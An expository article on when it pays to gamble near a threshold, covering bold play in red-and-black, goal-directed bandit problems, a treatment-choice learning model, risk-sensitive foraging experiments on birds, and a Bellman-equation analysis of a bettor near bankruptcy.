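The last column explains the others. At p = 0.4 the gambler loses an average of 0.2 per unit staked, so the expected final fortune is 10 minus 0.2 times the total staked. Because the final fortune is either 0 or 20, the probability of success is its expected value divided by 20. This is (10 − 2)/20 = 0.4 for a single bet of 10 and (10 − 9.66)/20 = 0.017 for unit bets. The gambler should therefore stake as little in total as possible before reaching 0 or 20 if the game is unfavourable, while a larger total is better if the game is favourable.

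Bold play means staking the whole fortune, or just the amount still needed if that is less. With 15 units and a target of 20, a bold gambler stakes 5 and, after a loss, stakes the remaining 10. If each bet wins with probability p = 0.4, the gambler reaches the target with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no other policy does better when the game is unfavourable. An animal that will starve unless it finds a large meal faces a similar choice.

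Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, proved that timid play, which always stakes one unit, is best in favourable games with whole-unit stakes. Ross remarks that the result seemed to be well known but that nobody had specifically proved it. If the casino accepts smaller bets, the gambler can do better. Half-unit bets raise the chance of doubling 10 units at p = 0.6 from 0.983 to 0.9997. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium between two opponents in which the disadvantaged player plays boldly and the favoured one timidly.

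Bold play isn't the only optimal policy in an unfavourable game. With 3 units and a target of 8, a bold gambler stakes 3, and at p = 0.4 reaches the target with probability 0.256. Another gambler could first try to reach 4 by staking 1, then 2 if that bet loses, and stake everything on reaching 4. This policy has the same probability of success.

A limit on stakes can make bold play suboptimal, as Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (1972). Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. Under bold play, the gambler stakes 30. A loss leaves 19, and three straight wins then lead to 38, 68 and 98, so a fourth is needed. Staking 29 instead leaves 20 after a loss, and three wins lead to 40, 70 and 100. If wins are rare enough, this makes 29 the better stake. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*,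 proved that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is suboptimal for some fortunes at every win probability p below one half. It remains optimal if the limit is a third of the target, a quarter, a fifth and so on.

The best stake also depends on the gambler's goal. Ross considered gamblers who have no target and want to keep playing. In an unfavourable game, timid play gives the longest expected playing time, but it doesn't always give the best chance of lasting a given number of bets. With 2 units and p = 0.1, a timid gambler plays 2.5 bets on average and has a 4.4% chance of playing at least five. A gambler who stakes both units first and then plays timidly averages 1.5 bets but has a 10% chance of playing at least five, because winning the first bet leaves 4 units, enough for four more bets.

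Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1973), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found that not knowing whether the game is favourable hardly matters if stakes can be as small as one likes. The gambler sets aside a tiny part of the fortune and plays boldly with the rest. If that is lost, the gambler tries to rebuild with very small stakes before playing boldly again. Setting the money aside barely changes the chance of reaching the target if the game is unfavourable, and if it is favourable, the gambler is certain to rebuild as often as necessary and eventually reach the target.

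With whole-unit stakes, information about the odds does matter. If the target is 8 and the gambler has 5, a first stake of 1 is optimal for every known p. But if p is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, Berry and colleagues calculated that the best first stake is 3. One difficulty with staking 1 is that a loss leaves the gambler with 4 units, where the best stake is 4 if p is 1/4 and 1 if p is 3/4.

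### The unknown arm as a last resort

In *Two-armed bandits with a goal*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) fix every stake at one unit and instead let the gambler choose between two arms, one with a known probability of winning and one with an unknown probability. The gambler still wants to reach G before going broke.

In the first example, the known arm is fair. With probability r, the unknown arm always wins; otherwise it always loses. Suppose the target is 10, the gambler has 5 and r = 0.6. The best policy plays the fair arm until only one unit is left, and only then tries the unknown arm, even though the unknown arm is more likely to win the next bet and a single pull would reveal which kind it is.

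| | Unknown arm tried first | Unknown arm tried with the last unit | Unknown arm never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if it always wins | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success if it always loses | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| Overall, with r = 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.778 | 0.5 |

If the unknown arm always wins, it will take the gambler to the target from 1 unit as surely as from 5, so waiting to try it loses nothing. If it always loses, a gambler who tries it immediately has 4 units left and a 4/10 chance of reaching the target with the fair arm. A gambler who plays the fair arm first, and tries the unknown arm only when down to 1 unit, has a 4/9 chance of reaching 10 without losing a unit on the unknown arm.

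For the same reason, waiting is slightly better even when the gambler is almost sure that the unknown arm is perfect. At r = 0.99, waiting succeeds with probability 0.9944, compared with 0.9940 for trying the arm immediately. With one unit left, the fair arm alone would succeed with probability 1/G, so the unknown arm is worth trying if r is at least 1/G, or 0.1 here.

In the ordinary bandit, which gives a reward in every round, the player should try the unknown arm first, if at all. Here the gambler is rewarded only for reaching the target, no matter how long it takes. Waiting takes 20 bets on average in the example, so even a modest penalty for delay could outweigh the gain of 0.018.

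The ruin level is the only thing that forces the gambler to stop waiting and try the unknown arm. Berry and Fristedt also consider a gambler with unlimited credit, whose known arm is unfavourable and whose unknown arm is either even worse or favourable. This gambler can always do slightly better by going further into debt before trying the unknown arm, but waiting forever would mean never trying it. No policy is therefore best, though some come as close as one likes to the upper limit on the chance of success.

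### Proof by excessive functions

We can show that no other policy beats 0.778 by using a method that Dubins and Savage developed. It requires checking only one pull at a time, whereas comparing all the policies would be hopeless.

Let W(k, r) be the success probability of the proposed policy for a gambler with k units who believes the unknown arm is perfect with probability r. W is excessive if no pull of either arm, from any position, can raise its expected value. If W is excessive, its expected value can never rise during play under any rival policy. At the end, W is 1 if the gambler has reached the target and 0 if the gambler is broke, so its expected value equals the rival policy's probability of success. That probability can't exceed the value of W at the start.

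In the example, when r is at least 1/G,

W(k, r) = r + (1 − r)(k − 1)/(G − 1).

The first term covers a perfect arm, with which the gambler always succeeds, and the second covers a worthless arm, in which case success depends on the gambler reaching G before 1 by playing the fair arm.

With two or more units, pulling the fair arm leaves the expected value of W unchanged, because W is a straight line in k. Pulling the unknown arm gives r + (1 − r)(k − 1)/G, which is lower by

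(1 − r)(k − 1) / (G(G − 1)).

For 5 units and r = 0.6, this equals 0.018, the advantage of waiting over testing at once. With one unit, the proposed policy pulls the unknown arm, and W equals r. Pulling the fair arm instead lowers the expected value by (rG − 1)/(2(G − 1)), which is nonnegative when r is at least 1/G. Neither deviation helps, so W is excessive and the policy is optimal. A similar check shows that the gambler should never try the unknown arm if r is below 1/G.

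Ross proved the result on timid play in much the same way. In a favourable game, with W given by the gambler's ruin formula, a stake of j units cannot raise the expected value of W if

p c^j + q c^(−j) ≥ 1.

At j = 1 the left side is q + p = 1. It increases with j, so larger stakes only do harm.

It isn't always enough to choose an action that looks best in the Bellman equation. Ross repeats an example by Ralph Strauch in which a player at stage i can stop and collect 1 − 1/i, or move on to the next stage. Moving on always looks right because a larger reward lies ahead, but a player who always moves on never collects anything. An excessive-function proof avoids this trap by starting from the probability of success that a policy really achieves. (If the target is infinitely far away, the proof also requires that this probability approach 1 as the fortune grows, whatever the gambler believes.)

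### When to try the risky arm early

The last-resort rule extends to any unknown arm that is either perfect or no better than the known one. A single failure shows that such an arm is no better, and Berry and Fristedt show that the gambler should try it, if at all, when one unit above ruin.

The advice changes if the unknown arm is either worthless or somewhat better than the known arm, but not perfect. A single success then proves that the unknown arm is better, but a failure doesn't prove that it is worthless. In one example, the known arm wins with probability 0.6 and the unknown arm with probability either 0.625 or 0. The gambler has 2 units, believes there is a 32/35 chance that the unknown arm's probability is 0.625, and wants to play forever without going broke.

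The gambler should try the unknown arm immediately. If it fails, the probability that it is the better version drops to 4/5, and the gambler should use the known arm until the fortune reaches 3 before trying again. After a second failure the probability is 3/5, and the next attempt should wait until the fortune reaches 14. After a third failure the probability is 9/25, and the gambler should never try the arm again at any fortune. A gambler who starts with at least 16 units should make all three attempts in a row.

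The better arm in this example helps little when the gambler is nearly broke. With one unit left, it offers a 40% chance of never going broke, compared with 33% for the known arm. To benefit from it, the gambler needs to find it while they still have enough money to survive a few failed attempts. This means leaving the known arm just after a win, when the fortune reaches 3 or 14. In the first-failure game with independent arms, by contrast, the player could always stay on a winning arm.

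A finite target gives a wealthy gambler a reason not to experiment, since there is little time left to use the result. Suppose the target is 4 and the known arm wins with probability 0.74. The unknown arm has about a 2.4% chance of being worthless, and otherwise wins with probability 0.75. The gambler should try the unknown arm with 2 units but not with 1 or 3, because a loss at 1 unit would mean ruin, and a gambler with 3 units will probably reach the target using the known arm. The best policy can therefore be to experiment only at intermediate wealth, although in this example trying the unknown arm at 2 units raises the chance of success by only about two in a million.

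In another case, the best choice need not depend on the gambler's fortune. Suppose the unknown arm wins with probability 0.75 or 0.25, the known arm wins with probability 0.6, and there is no upper target. One optimal policy is to play the unknown arm whenever it is more likely to be the 0.75 arm than the 0.25 arm, and the known arm otherwise. A rich gambler can sometimes depart from this rule without doing worse, but should still avoid the unknown arm when it is more likely to be the 0.25 arm.

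Berry and Fristedt had medical treatment in mind, with the fortune representing the patient's condition, which improves or worsens by one level after each treatment. The patient is beyond cure at the lower limit and well at the upper limit. One of the two treatments may be "no treatment". They observe that doctors reserve risky treatments of unknown effectiveness for the advanced stages of some diseases, as in their first example. For other diseases, doctors use them only while the patient is relatively healthy, as in the example with repeated attempts.

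By this reasoning, a doctor can hold back a new treatment if it could still rescue a patient who is close to death. If the treatment offers only a modest improvement, waiting may use up the strength the patient needs to benefit from it. Berry and Fristedt say their least realistic assumption is probably that only an eventual cure matters, not how long the patient is ill. Counting time spent ill would weaken the case for waiting, just as a penalty for delay would for the gambler.

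### Learning the odds over many patients

A single patient may die before anyone learns much about a treatment, but a hospital can apply what it learns to the next patient. *Gambler's Ruin Bandit Problem* (Akbarzadeh and Tekin, 2016) models this as a series of rounds, each starting with a new patient at a health level between 0 (death) and G (discharge). A conservative treatment moves the patient one level up or down. A risky treatment, such as surgery, immediately ends the round in discharge or death. Each treatment's odds of success are the same at every level and for every patient, but the hospital doesn't know them. The aim is to discharge as many patients as possible.

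If the learner knew the odds, the best policy would be to use the conservative treatment at level 2 and above, and to operate at level 1 if surgery is at least as likely to succeed as the conservative treatment would be from there. The gambler's ruin formula gives the cut-off for surgery's chance of success as (1 − c)/(1 − c^G), where c is now the odds of a step down against a step up. If both steps are equally likely, the cut-off is 1/G, the same as for the unknown arm in Berry and Fristedt's first example, where trying that arm with one unit left is also an all-or-nothing bet.

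To see why operating earlier is a mistake, let f be the chance that surgery succeeds. Every level is worth at least f because surgery is always available. Suppose surgery were optimal at some level above 1, making that level worth exactly f. Conservative treatment could then do no better than f, so both neighbouring levels would also be worth exactly f. By the same argument, so would every higher level up to G − 1. But a patient at level G − 1 has some chance of discharge at the next step and can still have surgery after a setback, which is worth more than f unless surgery never fails. Only two of the original 2^(G−1) policies therefore remain candidates, one that operates at level 1 and one that never operates.

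Akbarzadeh and Tekin illustrate this with a simulation loosely based on stomach cancer, with G = 4. Chemotherapy moves the patient up with probability 0.45, and surgery succeeds with probability 0.3. Because 0.3 is above the cut-off of 0.18, the learner should operate at level 1. A patient at level 2 then has a 49% chance of success, compared with 40% for chemotherapy throughout and 30% for immediate surgery. These figures shouldn't guide real treatment, partly because the simulation's goal is three-year survival but its surgery figure comes from a five-year survival rate. The model also assumes that surgery works equally well at every stage, and the rule might change if healthier patients had better odds in surgery.

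A learner who doesn't know the odds will sometimes choose the wrong policy. Regret is the expected number of discharges lost compared with always using the best policy. Akbarzadeh and Tekin's algorithm estimates the odds from past patients and follows whichever of the two candidate policies looks better.

If the best policy operates at level 1, following it provides information about both treatments. The learner therefore keeps correcting its estimates, and the total regret stays below a fixed bound however many patients arrive. If the best policy never operates, following it provides no information about surgery. A learner that simply followed its estimates could then abandon surgery after a few unlucky operations, even when it should have continued. To prevent this, the algorithm adds operations whenever it has tried surgery too rarely. The required number of operations grows with the logarithm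 of the number of patients, and so does the bound on regret when the best policy never operates.

In the simulations, the requirement was about 128 operations over 5,000 patients. The theoretical guarantee may require more, depending on how close the true odds are to the cut-off, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

These extra operations can greatly reduce a patient's chance of success. In a second simulation, chemotherapy moves the patient up with probability 0.65, and surgery still succeeds with probability 0.3. The algorithm performs its extra operations at the patient's starting level. This lowers the chance of success from 92% to 30% for a patient who starts at level 3, but only from 50% to 30% for one who starts at level 1. Performing the extra operations only on patients who have fallen to level 1 would therefore do less harm per operation, but fewer patients would reach that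 level, so the algorithm would learn more slowly.

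## A foraging animal that must not starve

A small bird in winter can't feed in the dark, so by dusk each day it must have stored enough energy to last until morning, or it dies. Unlike the gambler with a target, who could play for as long as the money lasted, the bird must reach its target by a fixed time.

Suppose a bird can feed in either of two places that yield the same amount of food on average, one steady and the other variable. Its chance of surviving the night can be more than twice as high in one as in the other. Biologists before 1980 often assumed that foraging animals maximise their average intake, but a bird that did so would have no reason to prefer either place.

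### The energy-budget rule

Let R be the reserve the bird needs at dusk, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reserve it will actually have. A day's food is the sum of many small finds, so the reserve roughly follows a normal distribution, and the bird survives with probability

Φ((μ − R)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Φ always increases, so the bird should make the fraction as large as it can. If μ is above R, the fraction is positive and a smaller σ increases it. If μ is below R, the fraction is negative and a larger σ moves it up towards zero. The bird should therefore choose the steady place if its expected reserve exceeds the requirement, and the variable place if it doesn't. Stephens derived this energy-budget rule in 1981, and Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, retrace the derivation.

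Suppose the bird needs 100 units, and the standard deviation is 5 in the steady place and 20 in the variable one.

| Expected reserve at dusk | Survival, steady place all day | Survival, variable place all day | Survival, free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 95 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

With an expected reserve of 95, the variable place produces more very bad days as well as more good ones. The very bad days do no additional harm, because a bird dies whether it is 5 units short or 40. Bold play works for the same reason, and a similar reversal can occur near bankruptcy for a bettor who maximises discounted reward.

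Biologists call a preference for the variable option "risk-prone" and the opposite preference "risk-averse". These terms refer only to variance, so for a hungry bird, the risk-prone choice can have the lowest probability of death.

A bird can be more likely to survive at a place with less food on average. A steady place with an expected reserve of 105 gives a survival probability of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for a variable place with an expected reserve of 110. When the bird is short of food, the variable place may be better even if its average is lower. A variable place with an expected reserve of 97 gives a survival probability of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for a steady place with an expected reserve of 99.

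### Choosing again during the day

Stephens's calculation assumes that the bird picks one place in the morning and stays there. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, review models in which the bird can switch at any time. Under the best policy, the bird adds the food it can expect during the rest of the day to its current reserve. It should use the steady place if the total is above the requirement and the variable place if the total is below.

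A bird whose expected reserve exactly equals the requirement has an even chance of survival if it must stay in one place. McNamara showed that if it can switch between places, the chance is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₂ is the standard deviation for the variable place. In the example, this is 20/25, or 0.8.

The other entries in the last column follow from this. A bird that starts at 105 has a 32% chance of falling to the switching line before dusk, and from there it has a 20% chance of dying, so its overall risk of death is about 6%. A bird that starts at 95 has an 80% chance of reaching the line and then an 80% chance of surviving, so its overall chance of survival is 64%.

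Switching doesn't increase the average amount of food gathered. Birds on a balanced budget still average 100 units at dusk. The four in five that survive finish about 4 units above the requirement on average, and the one in five that dies finishes about 16 below it, so the surpluses and shortfalls cancel.

If the options also differ in average yield, the switching line moves, but the bird should still choose the steadier option above it and the more variable one below it. Houston and McNamara (1985) applied this to a bird that encounters two kinds of prey, one more profitable than the other. In their example, ignoring the poorer prey gives the highest average intake, because eating it takes too much time. Late in the day, a well-fed bird should still eat both kinds, since this makes its intake steadier. A bird in danger of starving overnight should take only the better prey, which makes its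 intake higher on average and more variable.

### Starvation before dusk

So far the bird can die only at night. Suppose instead that it feeds continuously and dies as soon as its reserve reaches zero. In each period, the reserve rises by one unit with probability p, falls by one with probability q, and otherwise stays the same. If p is greater than q, a bird with x units eventually starves with probability (q/p)^x, as in the gambler's ruin problem.

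Two places may have the same average gain but very different values of q/p. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, a bird with 3 units has a 12.5% chance of ever starving. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the chance is 51%. The first, steadier place is better at every level of reserves, even for a bird one unit from death. Low reserves alone are therefore not a reason to gamble. The hungry bird at dusk should gamble because the steady option will probably kill it, whereas here the steady option gives the bird time to recover.

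Interruptions to foraging, such as bad weather, can change this. In an example by Barnard and colleagues, the animal should choose the safer option when its reserves are very low, the riskier option when they are intermediate, and the safer option again when they are high. At intermediate levels it is in little immediate danger, but it needs a larger reserve to survive the next interruption.

A small bird must survive many winter nights but can carry only a few days' worth of energy. McNamara and Houston look for the policy with the lowest long-run death rate. If the average food supply is adequate, the bird should play safe early in the day, whatever its reserves. Towards dusk, a bird with very low reserves should still avoid immediate starvation, one with somewhat larger reserves should gamble, and one with large reserves should play safe.

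In such an environment, a bird that always played safe would die only slightly more often than one that followed the best policy, while a bird that always gambled would die much more often. Few living birds are in the state that calls for a gamble, because those that enter it usually die soon afterwards. Natural selection should therefore favour caution strongly and well-timed gambling only weakly.

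The advantage is much larger if food is so scarce that reserves fall on average wherever the bird feeds. In one of McNamara and Houston's calculations that leaves out nights, 91 in 10,000 birds die per period if they can use only the steadiest option, 52 if they can use only the most variable one, and 29 if they can switch between the two. Whether we should expect birds to have evolved to gamble therefore depends on how often their ancestors met such conditions.

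### Predators

Feeding can also expose a bird to predators. Suppose a thicket is completely safe from hawks and gives a bird an expected reserve of 105 at dusk, with a standard deviation of 5. Open ground gives an expected reserve of 115, with the same standard deviation, but hawks kill 10% of the birds that feed there during the day. A bird's chance of living until morning is 0.84 if it feeds in the thicket and 0.90 if it feeds in the open.

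If the bird starts the day with 5 more units, its chance of survival rises to 0.98 in the thicket but stays at 0.90 in the open. The hawk reduces the chance by about 0.10 in the open at either level of reserves, while the extra food there adds 0.16 for the hungrier bird and 0.02 for the other. The policy that minimises total mortality is therefore to forage in the open with the lower reserves and in the thicket with the higher. A bird that only minimised its exposure to hawks would choose the thicket in both cases, and one that only maximised its intake would choose the open.

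If the hawk killed 20% of the birds in the open, even the hungrier bird should stay in the thicket. This fits *The paradox of risk allocation* (Ferrari, Sih and Chivers, 2009), which reports that in numerous studies, prey tend to watch more and forage less when predation risk is high.

A predator that is equally dangerous everywhere has no effect on the policy that maximises survival, because it multiplies the survival probability of every option by the same factor. It can affect the best policy when the animal also needs energy to reproduce. In McNamara and Houston's model, an animal turns surplus food into offspring. If food is plentiful enough for reserves to grow on average and there are no predators, the animal should always choose the safer option. With predators, it should gamble once its reserves are high, because the safer option is slower and the animal may be killed before it reaches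 the breeding level.

### Juncos and millet seeds

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam ran the first direct test of the rule in 1980, using yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds. The same birds preferred a constant reward when they could expect enough food for the day and a variable one when they could not.

In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) repeated the test with a related species. Four birds lived in separate aviaries at 10 °C with ten hours of light. A 19-gram junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, so it needed another 602 after that. Caraco then removed the food for one, two or four hours before supplying seeds at a fixed average rate.

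In each experiment, one dish always held the same number of seeds, for example three. The other held one or five with equal probability. A bird first made 24 forced visits, 12 to each dish, and then 25 free choices. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one dish as a preference.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds by lights-out (602 needed) | Preferred constant dish | No clear preference | Preferred variable dish |
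|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The reversal is very clear, although it comes from very few animals. Two of the birds went through the positive, negative and balanced treatments in that order. In the balanced treatment, each preferred the variable dish only once, so the gambling was not simply a habit they acquired over time.

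The juncos' preferences were strongest where the choice of dish made almost no difference to survival. At 60 seeds an hour, a bird would have ended the day 332 seeds short. Even with the most variable dish in that treatment, the standard deviation of the day's total would have been only about 33 seeds, so gambling had practically no chance of making up the shortfall. On the positive budget, the bird would have had 298 seeds to spare, and the chance of falling short with any of the variable dishes was below one in 100,000. The juncos may have been following a cue such as hunger, which could be a good guide in the wild but not in this aviary.

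A reviewer of Caraco's paper suggested another limitation. The experiment resembles a good environment that suddenly gets worse, and a bird in a permanently poor environment might do better to use less energy and remain cautious.

### How often the switch appears

Later experiments gave the rule much less support. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) tabulated 59 studies of how animals respond to variability. Animals almost always preferred a variable delay before food to a constant one. When the amount of food varied, they mostly preferred a constant amount or showed no preference.

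Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) looked at 35 experiments that manipulated the energy budget, and only 10 found the predicted switch. Failures became more common over time. Kacelnik and El Mouden also thought the published record probably favoured positive results, which would make the true success rate even lower.

Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, agree that the data do not match the rule, though they don't offer a new count. They list experiments in which eight kinds of animal, including pigeons, rats, gorillas and humans, preferred a variable amount to a constant one with the same mean. The procedure can matter as much as the species. Gorillas and orangutans showed no preference when a single cup might or might not hide a reward, but gambled when the reward was under one of several cups, although the odds were the same.

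Some of the failed tests may be weak evidence about small birds, because failures have tended to involve larger animals, which can usually survive a day without enough food. Houston and Rosenström also point out that the "predicted switch" was the experimenters' own prediction, and they may have misjudged the conditions to which the animals had adapted.

Lim and colleagues offer a more general defence, which is that selection on the choice is weak when the expected reserve is far above or below the requirement, so an animal that shows no preference there doesn't refute the rule. In the earlier example, choosing a food supply with a standard deviation of 20 over a constant one lowers the probability of survival by 0.40 at an expected reserve of 105, by 0.16 at 120 and by less than 0.01 at 150. This is a good reason to discount some of the failures, but it applies equally to successes far from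 the requirement, including the juncos', because weak selection is compatible with any preference.

Some studies of people and plants have also had positive results. Christensen (2023), in *Risk, reproducibility, and reproduction*, reports that people with low blood glucose were willing to pay more for risky food items but not for risky non-food items, as expected if the effect concerns energy. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce and in the constant pot when they were plentiful. Houston and Rosenström doubt that this was optimal, because a growing plant is affected by the order in which nutrients arrive as well as by the total intake on which a bird's survival depends.

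### Other explanations

Animals may have more than one threshold. Houston and Rosenström give an example in which surviving the night is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. A constant option that ensures survival but not breeding is worth 5. A moderately variable option that always ensures survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6. A highly variable option that leads to breeding half the time and death otherwise is worth 3.5. The animal should choose the moderately variable option, and rufous hummingbirds have preferred intermediate variance.

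The second threshold could also explain why animals in similar conditions choose differently. In *Social class influences degree of variance sensitivity in wild Siberian jays*, Ratikainen, Wright and Kazem (2010) offered wild birds three colour-coded options that differed only in variance. Breeding birds preferred high variance and unrelated subordinates preferred low variance. But a model with two thresholds is harder to test than the original rule, because it can predict gambling whether an animal's energy budget is positive or negative.

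Kacelnik and his colleagues argue that the preferences are a side effect of how animals perceive and remember rewards. In their scalar utility theory, an animal remembers each amount with an error proportional to that amount, and chooses by comparing one remembered value from each option. Suppose one dish always holds three seeds and the other holds one or five. The animal remembers five seeds vaguely, so five sometimes seems smaller than three, but it remembers one seed precisely, so one seldom seems larger than three. With an error of 40%, an estimate from starlings, the animal would choose the variable dish 43% of the time. For delays, where less is better, the same asymmetry favours the variable option, which matches what most experiments have found.

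This explains mild caution about amounts, but not the juncos' choices. They chose the one-or-five dish in 4 to 20% of trials on a positive budget and in 80 to 96% on a negative one. Houston and Rosenström add that when two options have the same mean and the variable one gives two equally likely amounts, the theory always predicts a preference for the constant option, which contradicts the experiments they list.

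Learning may also make an animal avoid a variable option. If the animal has bad luck with the option at first, it may stop trying it and never discover that it is as good as the alternative. Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010), in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, found that sensitivity to variance can arise as a by-product of rules that work well for collecting food. Caraco guarded against the simplest version of this problem by using forced visits, so that each bird sampled both dishes equally and got the same total from each.

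A psychological mechanism can be compatible with an evolutionary explanation. Shafir (2000), in *Risk-sensitive foraging*, reanalysed published experiments and found that the strength of nectar-feeding animals' preference for or against variable rewards depended on the standard deviation of the reward divided by its mean. The effect was not significant in other animals, though the range of variability in those studies was narrow. Shafir proposed that perception determines how strong the preference is and the energy budget determines its direction, but the energy-budget rule has failed in most tests.

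The order of an animal's choices may provide a better test of the energy-budget rule. A hungry bird that gambles and loses falls further below its requirement, so under the rule it should gamble again. After a win, it may have enough to choose the safe option. Yet monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after a win and abandon it after a loss, and rats also tend to repeat a winning choice. Houston and Rosenström think researchers should report such sequences in full, because averages over many choices hide them.

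## A bettor close to bankruptcy

For the hungry bird, an extra unit of food matters only if it changes the chance of surviving the night. A bettor who adds up winnings and losses values every unit equally, and so is neutral about risk. Near bankruptcy, though, this bettor's best policy can look timid in one setting and desperate in another, much as the energy-budget rule makes a bird cautious or bold.

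Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, works this out for a bettor with one safe action and one risky action. The reserve x is the number of units between the bettor and failure. The safe action changes it by a fixed amount s. The risky action adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts ℓ. The reward in each round is the change in the reserve, and γ is the discount factor. The Bellman equation is

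V(x) = max { s + γV(x + s), p[w + γV(x + w)] + (1 − p)[−ℓ + γV(x − ℓ)] },

with V(x) = V_fail when x is zero or less. V_fail is a penalty for failing, on top of the loss of all future rewards. Chen's two main examples both use γ = 0.95.

| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 with probability 0.65, otherwise −30 | +30 with probability 0.4, otherwise −50 |
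| Mean of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of failure, V_fail | −100 | −100,000 |
| Greedy policy | Always risky | Always safe |
| Reward-maximising policy | Safe in the 30 states nearest failure, then risky | Risky in the 16 states nearest failure, then safe |

### Caution in growth, gambling in decline

In the growth example, a bettor with 30 units or fewer goes bankrupt if the risky action fails, while a bettor with 31 units survives with one unit left. Solving the Bellman equation gives a value of about 61 at 31 units. At 30 units, the safe action brings the bettor to 31 and is worth 1 + 0.95 × 61, or about 59. The risky action is worth about 18 because it has a 35% chance of losing all future rewards and another 100.

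Even a bettor with a single unit should play safe for 30 rounds to reach 31 units. The reward-maximising policy therefore never goes bankrupt. It takes the risky action only when the bettor can absorb a loss, and rebuilds with the safe action after a loss.

Within the safe zone, the value function is

V(x) = 20 + 41 × 0.95^(31−x),

where 20 is the value of playing safe for ever and 41 is the extra value of having reached 31. Each step towards 31 adds more than the one before, so the curve bends upwards. Farther out it bends downwards, because another unit of protection matters less to a bettor who is already well protected. An upward bend normally favours gambling, but here the drop from 29 at one unit to −100 at failure outweighs it.

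In the decline example, both actions lose units on average, and every policy eventually leads to failure. With 16 units or fewer, the safe action leads to failure immediately and is worth −16 − 95,000 = −95,016. The risky action has a 40% chance of keeping the bettor in the game for at least two more rounds, and discounting reduces the weight of a later penalty. Its value is therefore higher, between about −88,400 and −86,800 depending on the reserve. Farther from failure, the safe action doesn't trigger the penalty immediately, so the bettor again tries to lose as slowly as possible.

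### What a loss costs compared with a gain

Far from failure in a growth environment, the risky action is always best. If failure were impossible, it would be worth V_∞ = m/(1 − γ), where m is its mean reward. Let u(x) = V_∞ − V(x) be the value that the bettor forgoes because failure is possible. Substituting this into the Bellman equation cancels the rewards and leaves

u(x) = γ[ p u(x + w) + (1 − p) u(x − ℓ) ].

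A solution that shrinks geometrically has the form u(x) = Cρ^x. Writing z = ρ^w and r = ℓ/w turns the equation into

γ[ pz + (1 − p)z^(−r) ] = 1.

The left side is convex in z, grows without limit as z approaches 0, and equals γ, which is below 1, at z = 1. It therefore has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and Chen shows that this solution governs u far from failure. A loss multiplies u by z^(−r) and a win multiplies it by z, so the value lost divided by the value gained approaches

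λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z).

In the growth example, z is about 0.60 and λ is 2.23. λ is this high partly because the loss of 30 is larger than the gain of 24, which would give a ratio of 1.25 even if the value function were linear. With equal gains and losses, λ = 1/z, which is still 2.14 at the same odds and discount factor. λ is 1.55 if the chance of winning is 0.55 and 4.34 if it is 0.8.

As γ approaches 1, the ratio for equal stakes falls to p/(1 − p), or 1.86 in the example. This follows from the gambler's ruin formula, since in a favourable game losing a unit of reserve hurts more than winning one helps.

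The ratio doesn't measure how large the effects are. With about 300 units, a win raises the value of the future by only 0.05 and a loss lowers it by 0.12. These amounts are negligible beside the immediate rewards of 24 and −30, so the bettor keeps taking the risky action. Far from failure, the value function has a λ of 2.23, but this has almost no effect on behaviour.

### How far the results extend

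Chen solved 495 versions of the model numerically. The policy reversals appeared throughout, and in all 69 decline cases the risky action was best in the states nearest failure. In 343 growth cases, the formula for λ had a median error of 0.14%. Chen also tried 48 combinations of odds, discount factor and payoffs in which losses were larger than gains. In each, making the gains and losses equal left most of the excess of λ over 1.

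The reversals don't require the bettor to know the odds. Chen ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, for 500,000 practice games per example. The learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in growth and 1.00 in decline. Correlation ignores errors in level and scale, but the learned policies also had the safe and risky zones in the right places. Random noise in the outcomes of actions, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss, changed λ by at most 9.6%. Noise in the safe action's outcome alone changed it by at most 0.41%.

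In the growth example, the bettor never incurs the failure penalty and λ doesn't depend on it, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter gambling. If V_fail were 0, a bettor with one unit would get about 36 from gambling once and then following the cautious policy, compared with 29 from playing safe. The safe action is best in all 30 states only if V_fail is below about −32.

The decline example depends even more on the penalty. With V_fail at −100, as in the growth example, the safe action would be worth −111 in the state next to failure, and the gamble less than −120. A bettor who stays in the game loses 16 a round, which adds up to −320 if the game never ends, so it is better to fail quickly at −100. Gambling becomes best in all 16 states only if failure is worth less than roughly −370.

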